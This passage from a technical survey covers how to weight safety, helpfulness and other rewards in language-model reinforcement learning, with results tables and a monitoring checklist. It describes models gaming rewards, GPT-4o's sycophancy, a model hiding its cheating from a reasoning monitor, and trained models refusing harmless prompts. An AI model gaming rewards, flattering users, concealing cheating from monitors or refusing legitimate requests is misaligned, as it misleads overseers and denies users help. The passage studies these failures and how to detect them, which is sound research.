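Predicted weights improved harmlessness and humour with almost no loss of helpfulness. But the scores come from the reward models that guided the training, so they don't rule out reward hacking. The reinforcement-learning baseline has exactly the same harmlessness and helpfulness scores in a separate test without humour, so it may be one model reported twice, and that model might never have trained on humour.

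The paper includes a theorem meant to prove that prompt-specific weights are better than fixed ones. It defines a gap between each policy and the best policy for the ideal weights. As printed, the theorem gives a lower bound on both gaps, and the bound for predicted weights shrinks with more training data. But the gap itself could still be large. The proof would need an upper bound on the gap for predicted weights, so the case for the method depends on the experiments.

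The method doesn't tie the predicted weights to the developer's priorities. If the network misclassifies a risky request as creative writing, it may give safety very little weight, and the policy then trains on the wrong trade-off for that prompt. A developer could combine the prediction with prior weights using the same geometric compromise as the tutoring system. Suppose the network predicts 0.1 for safety, 0.5 for helpfulness and 0.4 for style, and the prior weights are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. With a coefficient of 1, the combined weights are 0.26, 0.51 and 0.23.

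## Detecting reward hacking and unstable trade-offs

A rising weighted total can hide most kinds of failure in multi-category training. To find them, an engineer has to compare the total with the separate category scores, the weights, and a quality measure that training doesn't use.

### One category rises while another falls

The rising category is usually the one that is easier to earn. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, trained models on hard mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for using fewer than 200 tokens. These are the results for Qwen3-4B, where a problem counts as solved if at least one of four attempts is correct:

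| Training | Problems solved | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.6% | 497 |
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 |
| Equal sum | 22.0% | 9 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 21.3% | 9 |
| MO-GRPO | 21.7% | 9 |
| Constraint with a learned multiplier | 22.2% | 9 |
| Lower of the two rewards | 21.9% | 9 |
| Brevity reward gated on correctness | 58.1% | 175 |

The model learned to guess under every method without a gate. The models that guessed still solved more problems than the untrained model, so comparing them with it would not have revealed the failure. A model trained on correctness alone is a better reference.

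With equal weights, the sum favours guessing, because a wrong short answer scores the same as a correct long one and is easier to produce. This doesn't explain all of the low-weight runs. In a second test, Li and colleagues deliberately added a faulty reward for any negative final answer. On Qwen3-1.7B, they varied this reward's weight from 0.1 to 0.5, and every run ended with almost all answers negative and only 2% to 3% correct, compared with 31% when training on correctness alone.

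At weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the collapsed policy's total is therefore at most 0.9 × 0.03 + 0.1 = 0.13, while the correctness-only policy would score at least 0.9 × 0.31 = 0.28. Training ended far below a total that the model could reach. The likely cause is the problem described earlier, that a minor reward determines GRPO's whole update when no response in a group is correct. (On Qwen3-4B, the same weights avoided this collapse, so a weight that is safe for one model may not be safe for another.)

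In the logs, the easy category's reward approaches its maximum, response length often drops sharply, and the main category's reward falls, though it may rise first. In a simplified model with three possible actions, Li and colleagues show that the policy moves towards the correct behaviour for a while before shifting to the easier one.

Their repair is a gated reward. With $R_P$ for the main category, $R_A$ for the secondary one and a positive $\lambda$, it pays

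$$R=R_P\,\frac{1+\lambda R_A}{1+\lambda}$$

At $\lambda=1$, a wrong answer gets a reward of 0, a correct long answer gets 0.5 and a correct short answer gets 1. Taking the lower of the two rewards instead would give a correct long answer 0, so the model would get no reward for solving problems until its answers were also short.

Li and colleagues also propose a test for choosing which category to use as the gate. They train a separate copy of the model on each category for 300 steps, then measure each copy's KL divergence per generated token from the starting model. Training on the secondary categories moved the model 2.8 to 23 times as far as training on correctness did. A large shift suggests that the model has learned an unusual shortcut, though a legitimate new output format might also cause one. The researchers acknowledge that a small shift doesn't prove that a reward matches the developer's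 goal.

### Does a fixed sum cause hacking?

Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, attribute reward hacking to combining rewards in a fixed sum. With equal weights, a response that is only correct gets the same total as one that is only well formatted. They argue that this loss of information lets the policy settle on whichever categories are easiest. Correct responses then become rare in each group, which makes it hard for the policy to recover.

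The method, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), recalculates the weights from three signals. For each category $i$, these are the running average of its score, $\mu_i$, the running spread of its score, $\sigma_i$, and the latest change in $\mu_i$, written $\Delta_i$. The mean of $\mu_i$ across all categories is $\bar\mu$. The function $\mathrm{softplus}(z)=\ln(1+e^z)$ is smooth and always positive.

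- Relative shortfall, $S_i=\mathrm{softplus}(k_s(\bar\mu-\mu_i))$, is high for a category that lags behind the others.
- Volatility, $V_i=1+\lambda\sigma_i/(\mu_i+\epsilon)$, is high for a category whose scores vary a lot relative to their average.
- Recent progress, $P_i=\mathrm{softplus}(-k_p\Delta_i)$, is high for a category that has stalled or got worse.

With $K$ categories, AMRP multiplies the three signals and rescales the products so that the weights average 1:

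$$w_i=K\,\frac{S_iV_iP_i}{\sum_j S_jV_jP_j}$$

Yuan and colleagues tested AMRP on mathematics with rewards for accuracy, format and length. The length reward was full up to 2,800 tokens and fell to zero at 3,000. In the equal-weight run, the total rose from 1.445 to 1.973 between steps 35 and 40, while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The table gives Qwen3-4B's averages over three benchmarks. DRBO, a 2025 method by Chen and colleagues, has one version that favours improving categories and another that favours low-scoring ones:

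| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
| Equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| DRBO, improving categories | 51.2 | 95.6 | 95.5 | 80.7 |
| DRBO, low-scoring categories | 43.5 | 97.0 | 96.9 | 79.2 |
| AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

Only AMRP improved on the untrained model's accuracy, but it had the lowest three-category average of the trained methods. On DeepSeek-Math-7B, it raised accuracy to 18.6, from 15.9 with equal weights, and lost less than one point on format and length.

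These results show imbalance more clearly than reward hacking. The format and length scorers worked as intended when they rewarded a short, well-formatted wrong answer. The problem was the equal weighting, which gave such an answer 2 points and a correct answer that failed both checks only 1. The run counts as reward hacking only in the broader sense that the total reward was a poor proxy for what the developer wanted.

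There is also evidence of a training failure. The DRBO run that favoured improving categories beat the equal-weight run on all three scores, so equal-weight training failed to find a policy that was better on its own objective. This supports the claim that the policy got stuck, but not the claim that lost information caused the problem, since AMRP also reduces each response to one weighted sum and different score profiles can still tie.

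A stronger fixed weight on accuracy might have helped too. Yuan and colleagues tried fixed weights of 1.5 for accuracy and 0.75 for each of the other two checks, and reached an accuracy of 45.9. At those weights, a correct answer that fails the other two checks only ties with a wrong answer that passes them. Yuan and colleagues didn't report a fixed run with a higher accuracy weight. Using the 1.5, 0.75 and 0.75 weights as a lasting prior in AMRP gave 60.2, about the same as AMRP's 60.7 without the prior.

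Changing the algorithm also helped. With equal weights, GRPO reached 37.5, GDPO 52.5 and PPO 54.3. Adding AMRP raised GDPO to 57.2 and PPO to 57.8.

It is unclear how much each signal contributes. Removing any one of them lowered accuracy by 3.6 to 4.5 points, but the main results come from single runs. At the default settings, the progress signal lowers a category's product by less than 4% when the latest batch average is 0.1 above the running average, which seems unlikely to explain a loss of 3.6 points. Accuracy also ranged from 54.5 to 60.7 across the settings tested, and the default scored highest on the benchmarks used for the main results.

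AMRP also improved answers to questions that required citations. With Qwen3-4B, correctness rose from 38.4 with equal weights to 43.7, and citation quality from 63.7 to 74.6. With Llama-3.1-8B, correctness rose from 37.4 to 65.7, mostly because of a jump from 14.8 to 65.3 on one dataset. The training rewards and test scores came from the same automatic measures, so a jump that large needs an independent check.

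One example from this task shows the problem AMRP is meant to address. The answer in the source was Rob Davies, but the model wrote a fluent description of the Department of Trade and Industry, with a sound citation, and never named him.

In open-ended chat, AMRP raised the average score for helpfulness, correctness and coherence from 78.9 to 79.5 for Qwen and from 81.0 to 81.6 for Llama. ArmoRM provided both the training rewards and the test scores. The three categories were highly correlated, so there was little imbalance to correct. None of the experiments included a safety category.

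### The total rises while an independent judge's rating falls

In this case, the scorers fail to measure something, or the policy has learned to exploit one of them. For example, the readability scorer rewarded English text in a Japanese translation task. Lowering the faulty category's weight may only slow the problem. It is more reliable to read the responses that gained the most reward, fix the scorer and restart from a checkpoint saved before the two measures diverged.

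The judge must not share the scorer's weaknesses. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) discusses a 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues in which training on human preferences raised evaluators' ratings by 9.4 points while correctness fell by 1.8. The model had become better at convincing people, so more ratings of the same kind would have confirmed the apparent improvement.

Adding the judge to the training reward can also make it useless for detecting the problem. Xu describes work by Baker and colleagues (2025) on a model whose written reasoning openly revealed that it was cheating. When training penalised such reasoning, the model kept cheating but hid it from the monitor. Developers therefore need at least one judge that never influences the training reward.

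### The GPT-4o sycophancy update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and user feedback, and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable responses, which probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy.

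A reward can lose influence even if its nominal weight stays the same. Suppose one reward determines the whole advantage and a developer adds a second with equal influence. The first reward's correlation with the advantage falls from 1 to 0.71 if the two rewards are uncorrelated, and to 0.50 if their correlation is −0.5. OpenAI did not publish the reward weights for GPT-4o, so we can't say whether the change there was this large.

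Before release, OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to launch. It finished the rollout on Friday 25 April, changed the system prompt late on Sunday and began returning users to the previous version on Monday.

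OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and published no experiment that separates the effect of the feedback signal from those of the other changes. The account is therefore good evidence about the gaps in testing but weaker evidence about the cause. OpenAI has since said it will add sycophancy tests and block launches over behavioural problems even when user metrics look good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also promised changes to training techniques and system prompts.

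### The weights run to an extreme

Learned weights can collapse onto one category if they maximise the same reward as the policy. Rules that favour low-scoring categories can also produce extreme weights when scores are far apart. For example, AMRP's formula would give accuracy about 96% of the weight at the scores in the equal-weight mathematics run after step 40. This estimate assumes that format and length are pass-or-fail scores with equal averages, and that all three categories are making the same recent progress. Such a large shift may help explain why AMRP's format and length scores ended so much lower.

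A trade-off is unstable when a category's weight keeps moving in one direction after the category's score has stopped responding. The simplest fix is to limit each weight. *JudgePanel* (2026), which trains a compact judge model, raises a category's weight quickly when its score is below a target and lowers it slowly when the score is above. It keeps each new weight between a minimum and a maximum, then averages it with the previous weight. For the safety category, the developer should base the minimum on the lowest influence they would accept. A KL penalty towards prior weights also restricts how far the weights move, but less abruptly.

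### A faulty score misleads an adaptive rule

A rule that sets weights based on saturation moves weight away from a category that the policy has hacked, because the category looks mastered. It also gives more weight to a category with a broken scorer, because that category looks unlearned.

The following illustration uses invented numbers and the saturation rule of Wang and colleagues, which multiplies each weight by the share of the score range still left to gain (their $\gamma=1$). The developer starts with equal weights. The helpfulness scorer rewards padding, and the safety scorer gives zero to a random 40% of responses:

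| Point in training | Helpfulness score | Actual helpfulness | Safety score | Actual safety | Safety's share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 51% |
| Middle | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 67% |
| End | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 89% |

At the end, helpfulness has 0.05 left to gain and safety appears to have 0.41, so safety gets 0.41/0.46 = 89% of the weight. But the model is already safe, and only about 3% of the variance in its safety scores reflects real differences between responses, so most of the update follows noise. The smaller weight on helpfulness slows the padding, but the rule assigns it because the helpfulness score has little left to gain, even though real helpfulness has fallen.

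Other weighting rules have the same weakness. The random zeros would raise safety's coefficient of variation from 0.14 to 0.84, so SAW, He and colleagues' method, would also increase safety's weight. A broken scorer can produce a low average, a wide spread and no progress, and AMRP raises a category's weight for all three. Yuan and colleagues warn that AMRP doesn't check whether the rewards are valid.

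The harm a faulty scorer causes depends on the fault. In the test with corrupted length rewards described earlier, the saturation rule lost less accuracy than fixed weights did. Developers can't rely on that outcome, so they should check the scorer before letting a rule adjust weights based on its scores. If a category's weight rises for many steps but its held-out score doesn't, the developer should freeze the weight and score some of the same responses again. If a category's score approaches its maximum, an independent judge should confirm the improvement before the rule lowers that category's weight.

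### The weights swing back and forth

Weights can swing because the scores are noisy or because the policy responds late to weight changes. If the cause is noise, the weights change direction from batch to batch and the category's held-out score doesn't follow. If the cause is a delayed response, the held-out score follows the weight after a lag and the pattern repeats, as in the earlier example of an oscillating multiplier.

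Larger batches or more averaging reduce swings caused by noise. In most of AMRP's experiments, the running averages keep 90% of their old value at each step, so one unusual batch moves them only a tenth of the way toward its own value. However, they also take about 22 steps to reflect 90% of a real change. If the swings come from delay, smaller weight changes work better than averaging. Updating the weights less often seems fairly harmless in AMRP, where average accuracy stayed between 58.3 and 60.7 with updates every 1, 2, 4 or 8 steps.

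The scorer may also change during training. In *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chu (2026) added a learned reward term that reads a language model's internal representations. Over 1,000 steps, the term's output had a variance of 0.087 when it read the policy being trained and 0.002 when it read a frozen copy. Freezing every scorer during a run removes this source of drift.

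### Small changes give different models

When two responses have almost the same total, a tiny change in the weights can reverse their order. On the sleeping-tablet question, response B leads by 0.006 when helpfulness has a weight of 0.54, and A leads by 0.005 at 0.55. If the reference model gives both equal probability, the optimal policy chooses A this often:

| Policy KL coefficient β | Helpfulness weight 0.54 | Helpfulness weight 0.55 |
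|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.2% | 99.3% |
| 0.1 | 48.5% | 51.2% |

Xu proves the general version of this result. Without regularisation, the best policy can change abruptly when several actions are tied or nearly tied. A bonus for varied outputs makes the policy change smoothly but reduces the reward somewhat. The policy KL penalty has the same smoothing effect here.

Xu also tested a 72-billion-parameter model with separate reward models for safety, human values and general prompts. A slight change to the safety reward model produced large differences on safety and human-values benchmarks. So did removing about 200 prompts that annotators had found hard to classify as unsafe or normal. However, Xu compared only one model per condition, so the results might reflect differences between runs with identical settings, which Xu notes are common in practice.

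To tell whether the weights or chance caused a difference in results, a developer has to repeat the same configuration with several seeds. If results have a standard deviation of 2 points between seeds, two single runs have to differ by about 5.5 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. If the weights are the cause, the developer can choose weights further from the tie, raise $\beta$, or clarify the examples on which the categories disagree.

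### What to monitor

A stopping rule should pause the run and keep the last checkpoint that passed, so the developer can read samples before changing any weights. The limits below are starting points, and a few normal runs will show which ones cause false alarms.

A category's effective weight and its correlation with the advantage need separate checks, because safety in the earlier example had an equal weight but no correlation with the advantage. For sum-then-normalise, the earlier formula gives the effective weight. For normalise-then-sum, the nominal weight multiplied by the share of groups in which the category varies roughly measures its influence across the batch.

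The distance from the prior weights is the same KL divergence that the weight penalty uses. In the earlier example with priors of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, this distance is 1.2 for the collapsed weights at $\tau=0.1$ and 0.01 for the moderate weights at $\tau=1$. A limit of 0.1 would therefore stop the first run and allow the second.

To measure policy KL, the developer should sample responses from the trained policy and divide their total divergence from the starting model by their length. Without this division, a policy that has collapsed to nine-token answers may have a small divergence only because its answers are short. Li and colleagues found that measuring KL in the opposite direction, using the starting model's responses, could miss this shortcut.

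| Quantity | How to measure it | Stop and inspect when |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out score for each category | Use the same prompts at every test, and include a judge that training never uses | A category falls more than two standard errors below its best checkpoint in two successive tests, or the training total rises while the independent judge's rating falls in both |
| Effective weights | Average over all groups, counting saturated categories as zero | A protected category stays below half its planned share for 20 steps |
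| Correlation of each category with the advantage | Calculate within each group and average over 50 steps | A category that should improve has a negative average correlation |
| Distance from prior weights | Calculate the KL divergence after every weight update | The distance exceeds 0.1, or any protected weight reaches its minimum |
| Policy KL per token | Compare with a run trained on the main category alone | The value exceeds twice that run's value at the same step without a gain on the independent judge |

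## Results when the categories are safety, helpfulness and style

Most of the experiments so far rewarded correct answers, short answers or a required format, which a program can check. Safety and helpfulness are harder to judge, and a model can do well on one by failing at the other. A fair test therefore needs several measurements:

- how often the model complies with harmful requests
- how often it refuses harmless ones
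- how helpful it is on ordinary prompts
- how its style or length changes when the content stays the same

To measure safety, researchers use collections of harmful requests such as HarmBench, StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak, whose requests are disguised to get past a model's safety training. XSTest contains harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. To measure helpfulness, researchers often use a judge model to compare the trained model's answers with those of a reference model. Judges may favour longer answers, so researchers need to measure length separately.

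### How an average can hide refusals

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, average four error rates into one safety score. Three are rates of harmful responses and the fourth is the rate of refusals on XSTest. The table separates the two kinds of error for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. DirectRefusal, SafeChain and ThinkSafe train the model on example responses, and the last row is hypothetical:

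| Training | Harmful responses, average of three tests | Harmless prompts refused | Average of all four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0% | 0.4% | 39.1% |
| SafeChain | 44.4% | 1.6% | 33.7% |
| DirectRefusal | 21.9% | 50.0% | 28.9% |
| ThinkSafe | 24.9% | 1.6% | 19.1% |
| GRPO | 13.0% | 25.6% | 16.1% |
| A model that refuses everything | 0% | 100% | 25.0% |

GRPO beats ThinkSafe on the four-test average, although GRPO refuses a quarter of the harmless prompts. A model that refused every prompt would beat three of the five real models on the same average. Refusals of harmless prompts make up a quarter of the average only because the other three tests happen to measure harm. A developer who cares more about these refusals would rank the models differently.

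### Equal weights on four qualities

The simplest design gives every category the same weight. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation*, used it to train three Qwen2.5 models with GRPO, four responses per prompt and no policy KL penalty. A small reward model scored each response from 0 to 1 for politeness, meaningfulness, actionability and safety, and the four scores counted equally. All 7,000 prompts were attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and 1,000 of them served as the test set. The table gives the scores before and after training:

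| Model size | Politeness | Meaningfulness | Actionability | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.48 → 0.59 | 0.61 → 0.65 | 0.53 → 0.66 | 0.42 → 0.70 |
| 7 billion | 0.61 → 0.71 | 0.72 → 0.75 | 0.67 → 0.74 | 0.62 → 0.82 |
| 14 billion | 0.68 → 0.76 | 0.75 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.76 | 0.67 → 0.85 |

Safety improved most even though the categories had equal weights. Its starting score was the lowest or close to it, so it had the most room to rise. If safety scores also varied most within each group, safety had the largest effective weight, but the paper doesn't report that variation.

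The reward model that guided the training also produced these test scores, so they could reflect reward hacking. A small human evaluation gives some independent support. Three annotators compared the 7-billion-parameter model's responses to 100 prompts before and after training. They preferred the trained model in 72% of cases and the original in 10%.

The study used no harmless test prompts, so it can't show how much of the safety gain came from refusing more. In one example, the models were asked how a secret agent might get past facial recognition. The original model described known weaknesses in general terms and ways to defend against them, while the trained model refused. Li and colleagues count this as an improvement, but a reader could reasonably call it a needless refusal.

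They also tried a reward model that predicts only the combined score. With the smallest policy, safety reached 0.72, compared with 0.70 when the categories were scored separately, but meaningfulness fell by 0.02 instead of rising by 0.04, and the policy refused more often than necessary. This is weak support for separate scoring, because the differences are small and the experiment did not include PPO or other weights for comparison.

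### Rewarding the decision and the reasoning behind it

A reasoning model writes out its thinking before it answers, so a developer can reward that thinking too. *RAPO* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sums two rewards without weighting them. The first is for the safety analysis at the start of the model's reasoning. It is 1 if the analysis fits the risk, 0 if it is too shallow or too long, and −1 if it is missing or incoherent. The second is 1 if the model refuses a harmful request or helps with a harmless one, and −1 otherwise.

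The ranges of these rewards give the decision priority over the analysis. As long as every response includes a coherent safety analysis, as all did in the last training epoch, a correct decision with a shallow analysis earns 0 + 1 = 1, while a wrong decision with an ideal analysis earns 1 − 1 = 0. Tripling the weight on the analysis would reverse this order, because the totals would become 0 + 1 = 1 and 3 − 1 = 2.

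The training prompts were half harmful and half harmless. The starting model judged both rewards, but a separate HarmBench classifier judged the attacks in the final tests, reading the model's reasoning as well as its answer. In the table, plain GRPO rewards only the decision:

| Model | Training | Successful WildJailbreak attacks | XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 62.3% | 99.2% |
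| | GRPO | 38.5% | 95.2% |
| | RAPO | 7.4% | 90.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | None | 70.9% | 97.6% |
| | GRPO | 31.4% | 95.0% |
| | RAPO | 15.8% | 91.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | None | 68.7% | 96.0% |
| | GRPO | 42.5% | 95.2% |
| | RAPO | 5.6% | 93.6% |

RAPO made all three models much harder to attack, and their scores on a general knowledge and reasoning test fell by less than 3 points. However, the trained models refused more harmless prompts than the original models did. The larger Qwen model failed to answer 9.6% of these prompts, compared with 0.8% before training. Wei and colleagues say RAPO reduces the over-refusal common in supervised methods, which is true in some comparisons. For example, one supervised method left Qwen3-1.7B answering only 74.0% of the harmless prompts.

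The WildJailbreak results may also overstate the models' safety, because most of the harmful prompts used in reinforcement learning came from the same research project as that test. On SorryBench, a separate collection, the rate of successful attacks on Qwen3-8B fell from 16.6% to 2.7%.

RAPO starts with supervised training on examples of safety analysis, which explains part of its lead over GRPO. On Qwen3-1.7B, this stage alone cut the success rate of WildJailbreak attacks from 70.9% to 36.1%. Adding reinforcement learning lowered the rate to 34.4% with the analysis reward alone, 22.3% with the decision reward alone, and 15.8% with both. The ablation leaves out XSTest, so it doesn't show which reward caused the extra refusals.

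### When every response is unsafe

GRPO gets no safety signal from a pass-or-fail reward when every response in a group is unsafe, so the reward can fail on the prompts where the model most needs safety training. In a preliminary experiment with such rewards, Chen and colleagues found that half of the groups of eight responses were entirely unsafe.

Raising the safety weight doesn't change this. If the total also includes a helpfulness reward, GRPO reinforces the most helpful of the unsafe responses.

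Chen and colleagues also found that unsafe responses became more varied during training. They attribute this to an entropy bonus, a common extra term that rewards varied output. If only unsafe responses are within reach and all have equal rewards, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\alpha},\qquad \alpha=\frac{\lambda_{\text{KL}}}{\lambda_{\text{KL}}+\lambda_H}$$

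where $\lambda_{\text{KL}}$ and $\lambda_H$ are the coefficients of the policy KL penalty and the entropy bonus. Both were 1 in the experiments, so $\alpha=0.5$. Two unsafe responses with probabilities of 90% and 10% would move to 75% and 25%. Without the entropy bonus, $\alpha$ is 1 and the probabilities stay the same, so this second problem depends on the training settings.

Their method, Beacon, changes GRPO in four ways:

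1. It keeps only the pairs of responses with the largest differences in advantage, which make up three quarters of each group.
2. For harmful prompts, it also trains the model directly on a safe example response, which gives it a target even if all its own responses are unsafe.
3. It uses different rewards for harmful and harmless prompts.
4. It applies an extra KL penalty on harmless prompts only, to keep the model's original behaviour there.

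The rewards come from ArmoRM, the reward model with 19 heads described earlier. With $r_s$ for safety and $\bar r$ for the average of safety, utility and honesty, a response in a valid format earns

$$R=\begin{cases}r_s & \text{for a harmful prompt}\\ \min(r_s,\bar r) & \text{for a harmless prompt}\end{cases}$$

Suppose a needless refusal scores 0.9 for safety, 0.1 for utility and 0.8 for honesty, and a useful answer scores 0.8 on all three. Rewarding safety alone would favor the refusal. Taking the minimum of the three scores gives the refusal 0.1 and the useful answer 0.8. This rule needs no tuned weights, but applying it requires knowing which prompts are harmful.

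The table gives some of the results for Qwen3-8B:

| Training | Harmful responses, HarmBench | Harmful responses, WildJailbreak | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% | 38.4% | 0.4% |
| GRPO | 27.7% | 30.1% | 2.0% |
| GDPO | 28.7% | 31.5% | 1.6% |
| Supervised training, then GRPO | 23.2% | 23.2% | 1.6% |
| Beacon | 4.0% | 2.0% | 1.2% |

GDPO did no better than GRPO on safety. This makes sense if uniform groups are the problem, because standardising each category separately can't create differences between responses that all have the same score. But the paper doesn't specify which rewards the GDPO run kept separate, so the result is a limited test of GDPO for balancing safety and helpfulness.

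An ablation shows how much the treatment of harmless prompts matters. With the first two changes alone, the model refused 14.4% of harmless XSTest prompts. Adding the separate rewards reduced this to 6.6%, adding the extra KL penalty instead reduced it to 7.8%, and adding both reduced it to 1.2%. (The ablation's safety averages are less reliable. One is 2.36%, although a refusal rate of 14.4% would by itself contribute 3.6 points to the four-test average.)

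These results have the strongest independent checks of the experiments discussed here. ArmoRM supplied the rewards, but separate safety classifiers judged the outputs, with Llama-Guard-3 used for harmful responses and WildGuard for refusals. GPT-6 and human annotators gave similar results. The average safety error was 2.1% for Beacon and 16.5% for GRPO according to GPT-6, and 1.9% and 16.8% according to the annotators.

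The starting model also affects the trade-off. After GRPO, the share of harmless prompts refused ranged from 0.8% for Qwen3-4B to 25.6% for the larger DeepSeek model. A reward that keeps these refusals low on one model may therefore not do so on another.

### Weights that depend on the prompt

Pragma-VL, an image-and-text method by Wen and colleagues, adjusts the balance between safety and helpfulness for each question. To label the reward model's training data, GPT-4o chose weights from five presets, such as all the weight on helpfulness or an even split. If GPT-4o's repeated ratings were more consistent for one category, the method shifted weight towards that category. This reduces noise, but it can take weight away from safety when it is unclear whether a response is safe.

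The resulting reward model then guided GRPO. These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The first four columns are win rates against the starting model, leaving out ties, and the last is the attack success rate on MM-SafetyBench:

| Training | BeaverTails-V, helpful | BeaverTails-V, harmless | SPA-VL, helpful | SPA-VL, harmless | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 48.8% |
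| DPO, harmlessness only | 37.1% | 48.6% | 26.9% | 45.7% | 43.3% |
| DPO, helpfulness only | 49.9% | 43.3% | 40.5% | 29.4% | 51.1% |
| Safe RLHF-V | 46.9% | 57.7% | 45.1% | 61.5% | 43.2% |
| Pragma-VL before GRPO | 58.7% | 65.5% | 70.5% | 65.3% | 41.1% |
| Pragma-VL | 62.7% | 67.9% | 87.2% | 87.9% | 31.7% |

Safe RLHF-V is an image-and-text version of Safe RLHF, the constrained method described earlier. Pragma-VL beat it on every measure here and improved both categories, apparently without refusing more often. On a test using images and questions that look harmless separately but are risky together, safe responses rose from 38.8% to 63.5%, and responses that were useful rather than simple refusals rose from 92.2% to 95.2%.

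Whether the changing weights caused the improvement is less clear, because Wen and colleagues don't report a GRPO run with fixed weights and the same category scores. Other parts of the method clearly mattered. Without an early stage that trains the image encoder to recognise risk, the SPA-VL win rate for harmlessness fell from 87.9% to 72.5%, even with supervised training and GRPO. GPT-4o both labelled the reward data and judged the final responses, so some of the gain may reflect its particular preferences.

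### Does the trade-off come from the training data?

In *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) attribute the apparent limit on joint safety and helpfulness to the prompts in the training data. They argue that rebalancing the categories during training, as methods like GAPO and RACO do, leaves this limit in place.

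They sampled 16, 32 and 64 responses to each prompt. On harmful prompts, more than 30% of the responses got the lowest helpfulness score, and drawing more samples didn't increase the share of helpful ones. Models trained with DPO on the best and worst samples were over 99% harmless but won only 53% to 54% of helpfulness comparisons.

Part of this conflict comes from the definition of helpfulness. The judge had to ignore safety when scoring it, so a proper refusal of a harmful request would score low. No choice of weights or data can produce a response that both follows such a request and refuses it.

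The final tests have no such built-in conflict, because they measure harmlessness on harmful requests and helpfulness on ordinary instructions. A model that can tell the two apart can refuse the first and answer the second. A limit on these scores therefore probably comes from training, for instance from a habit of refusing that spreads to ordinary prompts, which makes the data a plausible cause.

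The proposed method, MORA, combines a harmful request and a harmless one in a single prompt, so the model has to refuse one and help with the other in the same answer. One example pairs a question about how to get a legally parked car towed with a question about a technique in cognitive behavioural therapy. The preferred response is the safe one with the highest reward, and the rejected response is the unsafe one with the lowest.

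The table compares MORA with several DPO-based methods on the same pair of source datasets. MO-ODPO is the method of Gupta and colleagues that puts the weights in the prompt, MODPO adds a margin based on the other categories' rewards, and RSDPO trains on the sampled responses with the widest reward gap:

| Method | Harmless responses | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 46.7% | 50.0% |
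| DPO | 56.2% | 71.1% |
| MODPO | 69.4% | 75.0% |
| RSDPO | 94.0% | 70.1% |
| MO-ODPO | 95.0% | 69.1% |
| MORA | 96.5% | 79.1% |

MORA does better than every other method on both measures, which is good evidence that better data can improve the trade-off. But the improvement is smaller than a comparison with the 54% ceiling suggests, because that ceiling came from a different mix of datasets. On the mix in this table, existing methods reached about 70% with around 95% harmless responses, so MORA's lead at a similar level of safety is 9 to 10 points.

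Huang and colleagues also tested the effect of the amount of data by keeping 10,000 safety examples fixed and adding up to 5,000 combined prompts. Helpfulness rose steadily to as much as 73%, and harmlessness stayed above 97% once they had added the combined prompts.

The weights may still matter. The researchers didn't vary them on the old and new data, so we can't tell how much of the gap a better balance would close. In their experiments, the order of training affected helpfulness even when the data stayed the same. MORA won 73.2% of helpfulness comparisons when it trained for harmlessness first and helpfulness second, but 64.4% in the opposite order, with harmlessness above 99% both times. The category trained last seems to count for more, much as if it had a higher weight.

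The safety evidence also has gaps. Llama-Guard-3 classified the training responses as safe or unsafe and was later used to score the trained model's harmlessness. The evaluation didn't test harmless prompts that look dangerous, so the helpfulness score could miss needless refusals.

### Raters disagree about the scores

Anyone who sets a weight between safety and helpfulness assumes that people agree on how safe and how helpful each response is. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption with 1,095 raters in the United States and Germany. The raters scored 1,761 responses to gender-related prompts on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. Ratings of the same response differed in 85.3% of cases, including those where the difference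 was a single point.

Some of the disagreement was related to the raters' backgrounds. Men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% higher for emotional awareness than liberals did, and Black raters rated them 44% higher than White raters did. People aged 51 to 60 rated them as 40.6% less helpful than people aged 18 to 30 did. These figures come from a regression on ordered ratings, so they probably describe differences in odds rather than in average scores.

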